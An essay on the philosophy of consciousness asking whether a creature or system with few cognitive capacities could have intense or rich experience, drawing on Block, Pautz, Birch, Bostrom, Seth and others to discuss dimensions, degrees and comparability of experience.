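# Amount of experience and range of cognitive capacities: whether a simple system could have rich or intense experience

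## How much is felt and how much can be done: the two things that may come apart

Minds differ in how much they feel and in how much they can do. People usually assume that more intelligent animals generally feel more, so that a human feels more than a dog and a dog more than a snail. Philosophers and scientists of consciousness have begun to ask whether this is true, and in particular whether a system with very few abilities could have intense or detailed experience.

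We can imagine an animal whose only ability is to pull away when something hot touches it. It learns nothing from a burn and doesn't plan to avoid the next one, yet each burn hurts it as much as a severe burn hurts a person. We can also imagine a problem-solver that proves theorems, runs a business and holds conversations while feeling almost nothing. Neither description is obviously contradictory, but it is much harder to tell whether anything in the world fits either one.

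### Experience, access and capacities

Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A being has it when there is something it is like to be that being. Tasting coffee and having a toothache are examples. There is nothing it is like to be a rock, as Lee points out in *The Light & the Room*. Most people think that dogs and octopuses are conscious, and regard slugs as an open question. Lee also distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from being awake, responding to one's surroundings and being aware of oneself. A dreamer is not awake and a paralysed person may not respond, but it may still feel like something to be either. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes consciousness from intelligence because consciousness is not, or not primarily, a matter of what a system does.

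Cognitive access is the availability of a mental content as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. This definition comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who made the contrast between access and experience famous, in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). He does not require speech, because he wants the definition to include chimpanzees. His example is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Sceptics doubt that anyone can tell this case from one in which her brain registered the drill but she felt nothing until noon.

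The range of a system's capacities is how many different kinds of things it can do, such as discriminate, remember, learn, plan and report. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant, but its range is tiny because it can do little besides arithmetic. A toddler who cannot multiply has a much wider range, since she can recognise faces, learn words, look for a hidden toy and ask for food.

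Access and range are easy to confuse. Access is about whether a system can use a particular content at a particular time, while range is about how many capacities the whole system has. A brilliant adult lacks access to much of what goes on in her own brain, and a creature with only two behaviours might use everything it senses in them. So if people turn out to experience more than they can access, that would remove one reason for thinking that a being with few capacities could not experience much, namely that no being experiences more than it can use. It would not show that such a being could experience much.

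Functionalism is the view that ties feeling most closely to doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the doctrine that what makes something a pain, a thought or a desire is the role it plays in a cognitive system, not what it is made of. Similarly, a clock can use springs or quartz as long as it keeps time. In the encyclopedia's deliberately simplified account of pain, bodily injury tends to cause the state, and the state tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. The heat-avoiding animal has the injury and something like the wince, but no obvious capacity for the belief or the anxiety, and no competing desires for the pain to override. A functionalist who thinks pain requires the whole role will say that the animal is not in pain. One who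 thinks part of the role is enough can say that it is, but must still explain what would make the pain severe.

### Five ways in which experience varies

"How much is felt" can refer to several different quantities. Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, gives a partial list of five. Integrated information theory holds that the amount of consciousness in a system corresponds to a quantity called Φ (phi), roughly the information that the whole generates over and above its parts. Pautz drew up the list to press the theory's defenders on which feature of experience Φ is supposed to measure, but it is useful whether or not one accepts the theory.

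Experiences vary in intensity. A rock concert sounds more intense than a noise at the threshold of hearing, and a bright colour looks more intense than a dull one. Experiences also vary in complexity, or richness, which is how much content an experience has at one moment. The smell of mint has a simple content, roughly "something minty hereabouts". The sight of a street in Paris presents many shapes and colours at once, spread over many objects. Pautz suggests that a snail's experiences may be much simpler than a person's.

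Determinacy is how specific the content of an experience is. A tomato straight ahead appears to have a fairly exact shade and shape, while the same tomato at the edge of the visual field looks vaguer. Determinacy differs from richness, since a person who stares at a blank wall has an experience with very little content, all of it quite specific.

Pautz's remaining dimensions are access and repertoire. Degree of access is how much of an experience the subject takes into working memory to control action. It reaches its maximum when a person attends fully to something very simple. It may also be zero. Block has speculated that G.K., a patient with a brain injury, experienced a face without any access to that experience. Repertoire is the number of distinct experiences a creature can have. A person who goes blind loses a large part of her repertoire. Newborns have a smaller repertoire than adults,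 and snails perhaps a smaller one still.

Access and repertoire are both defined in terms of capacities. Access measures what the subject can do with a content, so it is nearly a tautology that a being with few capacities has little access. Repertoire, which Pautz calls a "capacity notion", measures what a creature could feel, not how much it feels now. In Pautz's example, someone looking at a white screen loses her entire sense of smell without noticing, which shrinks her repertoire but leaves her present experience unchanged.

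Determinacy normally goes with a cognitive capacity, since someone who sees an exact shade can tell it from similar ones. But Pautz imagines a species with no vision whose members, by some miracle, occasionally experience one specific shade of red filling everything, and never any other colour. Their experience would be fully determinate even though they would have no other colour to tell it from.

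The question is clearest for the remaining two dimensions, intensity and richness, because neither is defined by what the subject can do. A pain can be severe even in a creature that cannot use the information that it is severe. As for richness, we can at least describe a being that has the same experience over and over, one with many elements, but cannot pick out any of them.

Physiology also gives some reason to treat intensity as a separate quantity. Pautz collects studies in which the strength of a sensation follows the strength of a neural response. In one of them, activity in a part of the cortex that deals with touch matched people's ratings of the pain from laser pulses on the hand. He concludes that, roughly, firing rates determine intensity, and a small nervous system can have high firing rates too. But these measurements come from neurons working within the large brains of humans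 and monkeys, and a high rate may amount to severe pain only in that setting.

Whether the five dimensions add up to a single amount of experience is a separate question. Lee observes that trees vary in height and age without one being more of a tree than another, and conscious systems may likewise differ on the five dimensions without one having more experience than another.

### Four combinations

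If feeling and doing can vary separately, there are four combinations to consider. The entries below are only candidates, and nobody has established that the mixed cases exist.

| | Many capacities | Few capacities |
|---|---|---|
| **Much felt** | An alert adult on a busy street, or in severe pain | An animal that can only withdraw from heat but suffers badly; a brain organoid with no way of acting |
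| **Little felt** | A problem-solver without experience; a superintelligent machine | A thermostat |

The cells on the diagonal from the adult to the thermostat cause little controversy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses a human and a thermostat to check that its method for estimating the probability of consciousness gives sensible answers, which suggests that few people dispute either case.

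*Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) contrasts a "locked-in" brain organoid, a cluster of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, with a superintelligent machine to illustrate how experience and intelligence might exist separately. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a digital computer might match every human function yet experience nothing, or nothing much like what people experience.

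Some human states may also combine intense experience with little cognitive activity. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026) gives several examples. Advanced meditators describe a state of "pure presence" that is vivid and wakeful but empty of thought, self and objects. High doses of psychedelics can leave a person with intense experience but unable to perform intelligently, and a sudden severe pain can briefly crowd out thinking. These cases are more accessible than organoids because people can describe them afterwards. But a temporary loss of cognitive activity, even a complete one, is weak evidence about a being that could never do much. The meditator still has a full range of human capacities, and a brain that learned to speak and plan, even if she makes no use of them for an hour. The heat-avoiding animal never had that range.

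### Conceivable, possible, actual

The claim that how much a system feels need not match how much it can do has three versions, which differ in strength. People often mistake arguments for a weaker version for arguments for a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that experience and ability could conceivably be separated, meaning that one can describe such a case without contradiction. Philosophers usually use zombies as the example, which Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, describe as beings identical to humans in behaviour, brain and even chemistry but without experience. Block thinks that a robot with human information processing and no experience is conceivable, but admits that this is very controversial, so he offers a less extreme case. Some patients with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess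 well above chance about what is there. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X in the blind area comes to mind without any visual experience, giving him access to the information without experience of it. He also imagines the reverse, an animal that keeps its experiences after brain damage has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control. Of all his cases, this is the closest to a simple system that feels a great deal, although the animal was complex before the damage.

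Some researchers question whether experience without access is even conceivable. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) accept that experience and access are different concepts, but argue that every conscious state must have both, so content with no access is unconscious processing. Phillips (*In defense of a distinction*) answers that this settles by definition a question that evidence should settle. He says Block's distinction is mainly between concepts, and whether experience and access actually separate is a further question on which Block may be wrong.

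Phillips has the better argument in this exchange, but even the proposal by Mudrik and colleagues leaves room for strong experience in a creature with few capacities. For access, they require only that the content be integrated with other systems and able to have at least a minimal influence on what the creature thinks or does. This rules out experience that makes no difference to anything, but an animal whose pain makes it pull away might meet the requirement.

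A stronger claim is that the laws of nature allow this dissociation. Whether they do depends on which theory of consciousness is true. The main division, according to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), is between computational functionalism, which holds that systems with the same function have the same experience, and integrated information theory, which allows two systems to turn the same inputs into the same outputs but differ in how conscious they are. Other theories differ in how much cognition they require for consciousness. In higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only when the brain also represents itself as having it, and Sergent and de Vignemont note that young infants and species with simpler nervous systems might not be able to do this. The local recurrency hypothesis requires only loops of activity among sensory areas, without attention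 or self-monitoring.

Pautz remarks that most theories address what he calls the Ignition Question, which is when a physical system is conscious at all. A theory can answer that question and still leave open how strong the system's feelings are. For example, an undemanding theory may count a snail as conscious without settling whether its pain can be severe.

The strongest claim is that experience and ability actually do occur separately. The human evidence that Boly reviews mostly counts against ability without experience. When experimenters show people very faint images and have them grade their own awareness on a carefully validated scale, those who report no experience perform at chance. She concludes that most purposeful human behaviour requires consciousness, so a clever being that feels nothing would seem unlike anything found in people. She does accept experience without behaviour,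 since people often have vivid experiences that they don't act on. Boly supports integrated information theory, and researchers who tie consciousness to access interpret much of the same evidence differently. Chandaria and colleagues take the intermediate position that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, but that the features many theories treat as signs of consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs. If so, the two may occur together in most of the beings that exist, and exceptions would be possible but rare.

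### Why it matters

Whether intensity of experience depends on intelligence matters in practice mainly because of suffering. Sergent and de Vignemont note that people typically consider conscious beings morally more valuable than nonconscious ones, and that consciousness is central to debates about animal rights. In those debates, people often use intelligence as a proxy for the capacity to suffer because it is much easier to observe. This is reasonable for some kinds of suffering, since a creature with no idea of next month can't dread next month's operation. But that example concerns the range of experiences a creature can have rather than their intensity. If the intensity of pain does not follow intelligence, then intelligence is a poor guide to how badly a being can suffer, and a simple animal with a burn could be worse off than its behaviour suggests.

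Observers would also tend to underestimate the feelings of simple beings relative to those of beings that can do more. Chandaria and colleagues describe people as predisposed to see minds wherever they see purposeful behaviour. A being with a wide range of behaviour gives observers many occasions to credit it with feelings, while one that can only pull away from heat gives them very few, even if the heat hurts it a great deal.

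## Whether experience has an amount that can be compared

Anyone who says that a snail feels less than a person assumes that both have some amount of experience and that the snail's amount is smaller. Doctors rank patients in a similar way, on a scale of "levels of consciousness" that runs from coma to alert wakefulness, with states such as light sleep in between. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that it would be a mistake to rank species on such a scale, with crows somewhere above fish and fish above bees, because animals differ in too many ways for one scale to capture. Some philosophers go further and deny that anything can be more conscious than anything else.

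### Is consciousness all-or-nothing?

*The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that it makes no sense to talk about degrees of phenomenal consciousness, because a mental state either is phenomenally conscious or isn't. The post accepts that wakefulness and perception come in degrees. A patient going under anaesthetic is only partly awake, and someone looking into mist at twilight may barely make out a shape. But there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake, and on this view that is all consciousness requires.

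Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen gave two other arguments in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), which prompted much of the current debate. The first is that consciousness doesn't come in degrees, because it requires a subjective point of view and nobody can have more or less of one. In *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness* (2024), Lopez gives a parallel argument that consciousness does come in degrees, because it requires attention, which comes in degrees. The two arguments have the same form and opposite conclusions, so they can't both be sound, and Lopez concludes that neither settles the question as it stands. The form is invalid, because whether a requirement comes in degrees doesn't determine whether the thing that requires it does. Being a tall person requires being a person, which is all-or-nothing, but height comes in degrees. Reaching an Olympic final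 requires speed, which comes in degrees, but a runner is either in the final or not.

Their second argument is that if conscious states vary along several dimensions, one state may be higher on some and lower on others, and then neither is more conscious than the other. Bayne and Olivia Carter later gave the example of psychedelics, which seem to make perception and imagination richer but tend to impair attention and the will. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (Páleník 2024) reviews the replies to this argument. The main one is that some pairs of states might still have a clear order. For comparison, it may be impossible to rank two people's health if one has worse cholesterol and the other worse blood pressure, but a third person who does worse than both on every measure is less healthy than either.

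Consciousness may come in degrees even if, as seems right, it is all-or-nothing. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard gradable adjective, which applies to anything that has the relevant property to any degree above zero. "Wet" is another example. Any amount of water makes a towel wet rather than dry, but one towel can be wetter than another. Likewise, every being could be either conscious or not, while some are more conscious than others. Lee and Mankowitz also consider the objection that "what it's like" phrases sound odd in comparisons, as in "there is slightly something it is like to be a snail". They still think it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others.

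That conclusion is about language, and there may be no property that "more conscious" describes. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply it does. He also analyses what a graded property must be like to count as degrees of consciousness, and not merely as something that varies among conscious beings. Part of his answer, as Páleník reports it, is that having even a little of the property must be enough for being conscious. Presumably, a being with none of it would not be conscious. Self-awareness, for example, comes in degrees but is ruled out because a creature could apparently have none and still feel pain.

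Having a low degree of experience is different from being a borderline case. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that for some beings or states, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be that being or to be in that state. A barely damp towel is definitely wet, though not very wet, whereas a borderline case would be a towel for which there is no fact about whether it is wet. Similarly, a snail could be definitely conscious with very faint experiences, or it could be a borderline case.

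Whether consciousness comes in degrees matters less for suffering than it may seem to, because someone who thinks it is all-or-nothing can still agree that a severe burn hurts more than a mild one, and ask how badly a burn hurts a simple animal.

### Profiles instead of levels

Birch and colleagues propose replacing the single scale with a profile of five dimensions for each species. One dimension, perceptual richness, is how much detail an animal consciously perceives. It needs a separate score for each sense, since elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed experiences of sight. The vision score itself has three parts: how much the animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories.

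Evaluative richness is the richness of an animal's good and bad feelings. It depends on how many things affect those feelings at once and how sensitive the feelings are to small differences. In one experiment that Birch and colleagues describe, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber, and they put up with lower temperatures for sweeter solutions. The rats seem to have weighed taste and cold on a single scale of value, although it is less clear that they consciously felt that value.

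The other dimensions are unity, temporality and selfhood. Unity is how far an animal's experiences at one time belong to a single perspective. Temporality is how far they join up over time, from perceiving motion to remembering a past event. Selfhood is the animal's awareness of itself as distinct from the world. Birch and colleagues say it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They don't yet have numerical measures for all five dimensions, only broad comparisons. For example, they conjecture that experience is more unified in mammals than in birds, and more in birds than in octopuses and their relatives.

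Profiles describe differences between species better than levels do, but they do not help much in finding a simple creature that feels intensely, because none of the five dimensions is intensity. Evaluative richness comes closest, but an animal that could register only one crude evaluation, such as "terrible", would score very low on it, however intense the feeling was.

A further difficulty is that most of the tests measure ability. To find out whether an animal consciously perceives a tone, researchers may check whether it can learn that a puff of air follows the tone a second later, since there is evidence that humans learn this only when they are aware of both. To study selfhood, they check whether the animal uses a mirror to find a mark on its body. Success in these tests is some evidence of experience, but an animal that can only pull away from heat would fail nearly all of them, whether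 it felt very little or had no way of showing what it felt.

### What the numbers would mean

Comparisons along a single dimension can also be stronger or weaker, depending on the kind of scale. Suppose a woman rates the pain of three burns 2, 4 and 8. If her ratings form an ordinal scale, they give only the order of the burns, and she could just as well have written 1, 2 and 3. On an interval scale, the differences between ratings can also be compared, so the increase in pain from the second burn to the third is twice the increase from the first to the second. The zero is still arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so she could add 10 to every rating without losing information. Her ratings mean that the third burn hurts four times as much as the first only if they form a ratio scale, on which zero means no pain.

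The claim that a simple animal's pain could be as severe as a person's requires only an ordinal scale on which both pains can be ranked. A ratio scale is needed to say that the animal's pain is a tenth as severe, or to weigh the total pain of a thousand insects against one human's. Someone can therefore accept that the amount of experience can vary independently of cognitive ability while doubting that anyone could ever do such a calculation.

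Pautz asks which dimension of experience Φ is supposed to measure. He also asks whether this dimension, which defenders of integrated information theory call the "level" of consciousness, has a ratio scale and whether it has an upper bound. The theory implies that it has a ratio scale and no upper bound, because the same is true of Φ. So if drinking alcohol halves the Φ of a woman's brain, the theory implies that it also halves her level of consciousness, but it isn't clear what has halved.

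Pautz finds that none of his five dimensions fits the theory's level of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, says that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious, so the level can be neither intensity nor complexity. Access has a maximum, and so does determinacy, because no shade can look more specific than the most specific shade the creature can perceive. Repertoire may have no maximum, but Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch say that drowsy people are less conscious than alert ones, and a drowsy person can presumably still have all the same sensations.

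A defender might say that the level of consciousness is a further dimension that people have never noticed in themselves. Pautz replies that people should have some grasp of it if it drops whenever they get drunk or sleepy, as Tononi and Koch say. Until someone identifies the dimension, he says, the theory might as well be about the "bling-value" of consciousness. His objection also applies to anyone who ranks animals by how conscious they are without saying in what respect.

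### How weights decide who is more conscious

One could try to avoid the problem by combining the dimensions into a total. The table does this for three people, with invented scores out of ten for intensity and richness. The first is lying in a dark room with a migraine, the second is strolling through a crowded market, and the third is dozing in bed. The last three columns give weighted averages, with the weight on intensity listed first.

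| | Intensity | Richness | 70% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 30% / 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine in a dark room | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Stroll through a market | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Dozing in bed | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If intensity counts for more than richness, the person with the migraine is "more conscious" than the person at the market. Giving richness more weight reverses the ranking, though neither person's experience has changed.

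The result at equal weights depends on the units, so equal weighting is not a neutral choice. If richness had a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, its scores would double, and the market would score higher at equal weights, by 10 to 7.5. The method of combining the scores also affects the result. Multiplying them instead of averaging them gives the market 32 and the migraine 27. If the scores are only ordinal, neither the averages nor the products are meaningful.

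The person dozing in bed comes last whatever the weights, because both of the others score higher on both dimensions. Such pairs can be ranked without an agreed method of combining the dimensions. Páleník explains that a property with many dimensions may have no order, a partial order or a complete one, depending on how many ways of combining the dimensions are admissible. Lee has also raised the possibility that consciousness has very many dimensions. If it does, hardly any two subjects would be like the dozer and the stroller, with one scoring higher on every dimension.

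A theory of consciousness could in principle determine which weights are right. A person's purposes could also determine which weights to use. Someone deciding who should get a painkiller has good reason to ignore richness, but she is then comparing only how much pain people are in and no longer needs a total amount of experience.

### Is intensity one thing?

Pains are more or less severe, sounds are more or less loud, and mental images are more or less vivid. The philosopher Jorge Morales argues in *Mental Strength* (2023) that these are all cases of a single magnitude, which he calls mental strength. He holds that every conscious experience has some amount of it, and that this amount explains how intense the experience feels. If he is right, it makes sense to ask whether a toothache is more intense than the sound of a siren, but severity and loudness may instead be separate quantities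 that people describe with the same word, "intense".

The open questions in the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* include whether experience has an amount that can be compared, whether two equally intense pains could differ in their degree of consciousness, and whether that difference would make one of them worse. If so, even a perfect measure of intensity would leave out part of what makes a pain bad.

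The claim about simple creatures can be made without Morales's theory if it is limited to pain. It then requires only that the pains of different creatures can be ranked against each other by intensity. A magnitude shared by all kinds of experience would be more useful for creatures whose experiences are unlike any human ones, because we could ask how strong those experiences were without matching them to a human sensation.

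Researchers have trouble telling the strength of an experience from the strength of what it presents. This difficulty shows up in experiments on the "attentional blink", in which people watch a rapid stream of items for two targets. Dealing with the first target takes attention, so the sooner the second appears, the less attention is left for it. In early studies, participants rated how well they had seen the second target, in some cases on a 21-point scale. They mostly chose ratings near the two ends, as though they had either seen it or missed it. Anna Eiserbeck and colleagues suspected that such a long scale was too hard to use. In their 2022 study, they offered four options, from "not seen" to "clearly seen". The answers spread across all four, and ratings were higher when the gap between the targets was longer.

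Lopez takes this as moderate support for degrees of consciousness, but acknowledges another possible explanation, based on a criticism by the philosopher Matthias Michel. A person who reports a "slight impression" may have had a faint experience of the target, or a full experience of a target that looked faint. Similarly, someone who stares at a dim star sees something faint but may be vividly aware of it.

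With pain, it is harder to separate the intensity of the experience from the intensity of what is experienced. A dim star is dim whether or not anyone sees it, but a pain that barely hurts is a mild pain. Pain is therefore one of the clearest cases for asking about the intensity of experience.

### Two brains in the same state

The total amount of experience can also grow if there are more experiences, even if none is stronger or richer than before. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in identical physical states. He defends Duplication, the view that they produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, against Unification, the view that they produce only one.

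One of his arguments is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make the copy. The universe may well be infinite, and if it is, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain, because a brain in that exact state is already suffering elsewhere.

Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, through error or chance, some observers will get any given wrong reading of the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. We can trust our own reading because correct readings are far more common than wrong ones. But if identical experiences count only once, there may be as many distinct experiences of seeing the wrong figure as of seeing the right one.

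The arguments from ethics and science reject Unification because its consequences would be awkward, but a determined supporter could accept those consequences. Bostrom's appeal to intuition is more persuasive. If Unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight and stop at 10:34, only because it had entered and then left a state that no other brain in space or time shared. It is hard to believe that whether you feel anything depends on brains in distant galaxies that have no effect on you.

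Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines splitting it in half lengthwise. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then moves the two halves apart. Bostrom argues that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow through the lower half, so the two halves worked as one machine. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs whatever happened to the other.

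But the insulation could be imperfect. Bostrom models it as letting each signal across with a probability P. When P is 1 there is still one computer, and when P is 0 there are two. He also considers machines in which only some stretches of circuitry run in parallel. He concludes that some unreliable or partly parallel machines would have a fractional number of experiences, such as one and a half. All the experiences he is counting are alike in quality, so the half would not be a fainter or simpler experience.

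This is very hard to imagine, but the difficulty may lie with us. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* defends a similar conclusion about subjects, and suggests that they come in whole numbers only by an accident of typical vertebrate biology. Subjects are already hard to count in some real animals. Birch and colleagues ask whether a bird, whose brain lacks the main connection between hemispheres found in mammals, might be two subjects, and whether an octopus might have as many as nine perspectives. They say that current evidence doesn't settle either question.

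If Duplication is true, the number of experiences can grow without any new capacity. Two computers running the same program in step can do nothing that one could not do alone, except carry on if the other breaks. Similarly, a million identical simple creatures would have a million times as many experiences as one. But no creature would feel any more than it would alone, just as nobody has a severe headache when a million people each have a mild one.

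### Which claims can be true or false

The claim that amount of experience need not match range of ability also requires comparing abilities, which vary along many dimensions too. A crow and an octopus might be as hard to rank for ability as the migraine and the market are for consciousness. Comparing the heat-avoiding animal with a person does not raise this difficulty, because the person can do everything the animal can do and much more, and so has the wider range however abilities are weighted.

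When the abilities have a clear order, the claim about intensity is definite enough to be true or false. The claim is that a creature with a much narrower range of abilities than a person could have pains at least as severe as a person's severe pains. This assumes that pains in different creatures can be ranked together by severity, and nobody can check that by letting a creature choose between its own pain and another's. That limits how we can find out whether the claim is true, but doesn't by itself make the claim meaningless.

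Richness is harder to compare because it has several parts. A claim about one part in a single sensory modality, such as how much a creature sees at once, can be true or false. A claim about overall richness is definite only when one creature ranks higher on every part. Claims about number are clear if Duplication is true and the subjects come in countable units, but they don't imply anything about how much any one creature feels. Access and repertoire are also reasonably clear, but both are already defined in terms of capacities.

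The claim that a snail is less conscious overall than a person has no definite meaning without a rule for combining the dimensions of consciousness, unless the snail ranks lower on every dimension. Whether it ranks lower on intensity is the question in dispute.

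## Philosophical arguments for and against strong experience in a simple system

Those who think a creature with few abilities could feel a great deal usually argue that a feeling can be intense without being complicated, that human feeling depends on evolutionarily old and compact parts of the brain, or that only prejudice makes us think cleverer creatures feel more. Their opponents mostly rely on functionalism, the view that an experience is defined by its role in a system. On this view, a system that does very little has few roles for experiences to play.

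### One sensation can be overwhelming

A person with a bad toothache may be unable to think about anything else. The pain has little content, since it is mostly one sensation in one place, but it is far more intense than her experience of a crowded street. This suggests an argument:

1. An experience with very little content can be extremely intense.
2. So intensity does not require rich content.
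3. A system with few capacities may be able to have only experiences with little content.
4. So this limit is no reason to think that its experiences are faint.

The conclusion removes an objection to intense experience in simple systems, but it doesn't show that any simple system could feel intensely. That would also require a simple system to be enough to produce a simple experience, which doesn't follow from the experience being simple. A laser's light is simpler than a candle's because it is almost all one colour, but a laser is a much more complicated device. Likewise, a toothache may be a simple experience that only a complicated brain can produce.

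The first premise is also open to some doubt. Someone with a toothache worries about what is wrong and desperately wants the pain to stop, and both may be part of what makes the pain so intense. Worry is probably not essential, since a stubbed toe hurts badly before the person has time to think. It is harder to imagine someone in severe pain who doesn't want it to stop, and an animal that can only pull away from heat may or may not have anything like that desire.

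### Feeling and the brainstem

In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin (2026) argue that the evidence linking consciousness to cognitive complexity is weak. They consider only humans, because comparing species would require assuming in advance which ones are conscious. One of their examples is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months but later earned a college degree and wrote eloquently about her experiences. Another is a woman known as EG, who was born without a left temporal lobe, an area that usually plays a large part in language. She finished graduate school and learned Russian so well that she has dreamed in it.

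These cases suggest that rich experience does not require all the usual senses or the usual arrangement of the brain. But Keller and EG both had a great deal of cognitive ability, so their cases don't suggest that rich experience can exist with little of it.

Schleisman and Levin's evidence about the brainstem, at the base of the brain, is more relevant. Parts of it monitor the internal state of the body and seem to have a causal role in basic awareness, but they don't support language, deductive reasoning or imagination. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has built a theory of consciousness on the brainstem's maps of the body. Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms have also traced feeling to structures deep in the brain, and Giorgio Vallortigara has argued that sentience does not require "higher" cognition. Their reasoning is roughly this:

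1. In humans, feeling depends on old structures deep in the brain and not on the systems for higher cognition.
2. Many animals with little higher cognition have similar structures.
3. Structures that feeling depends on in humans are enough to produce feeling in other animals.
4. So animals with little higher cognition can feel.

The third premise is the weakest. The brainstem might be necessary for feelings only because it switches on the rest of the brain, which produces them. Schleisman and Levin remark that they know of nobody who has lived to adulthood without a brainstem, but the brainstem also controls breathing, so a person without one would die whether or not it contributed to feeling. Children born with a brainstem but without most of the cortex are a better test, although researchers disagree about what those children experience.

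Even if the argument works, it shows only that these animals feel something. In the laser-pulse study that Pautz cites, people's pain ratings matched activity in the cortex, not the brainstem. Perhaps the brainstem makes pain possible and the cortex determines how much it hurts, or perhaps the cortex only registers the intensity of a feeling that arises elsewhere.

Even a compact structure like the human brainstem contains many millions of neurons, so the argument supports strong feeling in a lizard more than in a creature with a handful of reflexes. Insects have no brainstem, so the argument applies to them only if another structure does the same job.

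### Is it a bias to rank minds by intelligence?

Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, describe a ranking of things by consciousness that most people seem to accept. Awake adult humans are at the top. Mammals and birds come next, along with babies and dreamers, followed by animals such as fish and flies, about which most people are unsure. Trees, jellyfish and bacteria are lower still, and rocks and radiators are at the bottom. People draw the line between conscious and unconscious things in different places, but they rarely change the order, so it would be surprising if someone thought that plants were conscious and fish were not.

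The ranking is about how likely a being is to be conscious, but people easily draw conclusions from it about how much the being feels. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Roelofs and Buchanan quote, says many animals appear to be conscious, "though probably to a lesser degree than humans".

If our intuitive ranking is just a bias, it is no reason to think that simple creatures feel less. Giulio Tononi argues roughly this, comparing such intuitions to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Roelofs and Buchanan reply that we can't dismiss the ranking so easily, because it comes from the same ability that we use to understand each other. We use that ability to see at once that a friend who falls over and cries is in pain, and when we apply it to a toaster, we find nothing to suggest that the toaster feels anything. Someone who gives the judgement about the toaster no weight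 needs a reason to trust the judgement about the friend.

Their own view is that this ability detects some kinds of experience and misses others. They argue as follows:

1. We can recognise an experience in another being only if it is of a kind that we have had ourselves.
2. We judge whether a being is conscious by first recognising particular experiences in it.
3. So a being whose experiences were all unlike ours would seem to us to have none.
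4. So when a being seems to have no experience, that is not good evidence that it has none.

Judgements that a being is conscious remain fairly reliable, because we make them by recognising something familiar, such as fear in a dog. Roelofs and Buchanan use this argument to defend panpsychism, the view that all fundamental physical things are conscious, but one can accept the argument without being a panpsychist.

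Roelofs and Buchanan's argument is less helpful for pain, because pain is familiar to us and they think that our intuitions about familiar kinds of experience are reliable, both when we judge that an experience is present and when we judge that it is absent. So if a worm doesn't seem to be in agony, their account gives us some reason to believe that it isn't. They say that recognising experiences can take effort and skill, so a careless observer might miss pain in an animal that shows it in an unusual way. But their argument applies best to a creature with intense experiences of a kind that no human has had, and those experiences might not be pain.

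Correcting a bias is also different from finding evidence for the opposite view. If a shopkeeper discovers that her scales don't register anything under a kilo, she can no longer trust a reading of zero, but her discovery isn't evidence that there is something on the scales.

### Keeping intelligence and consciousness apart

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth attributes the habit of linking consciousness with intelligence to three biases. These are the tendencies to interpret the world in terms of human values and experiences (anthropocentrism), to see humans as distinct from and superior to other life (human exceptionalism), and to project human qualities onto things that may not have them (anthropomorphism). He suggests that we assume consciousness and intelligence go together because we know we are conscious, think we are intelligent and feel we are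 special.

Seth mainly argues against the idea that machines will become conscious as they become smarter. But *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* warns that looking for human signs of consciousness, such as speech, may lead researchers both to overestimate it in language models and to underestimate it in animals that can't speak.

Seth thinks that logic and the laws of nature plausibly allow either consciousness or intelligence to exist without the other, but that in the systems that actually exist, some experiences may require particular abilities. Regret, unlike disappointment, plausibly requires the ability to reason about the consequences of actions and choose between plans. But the capacity for regret or dread affects which kinds of experience a system can have, not how intense they are. Seth also thinks that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all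 of them. If he is right, a very simple animal could be conscious while a clever machine is not, but being alive doesn't determine how strongly the animal feels.

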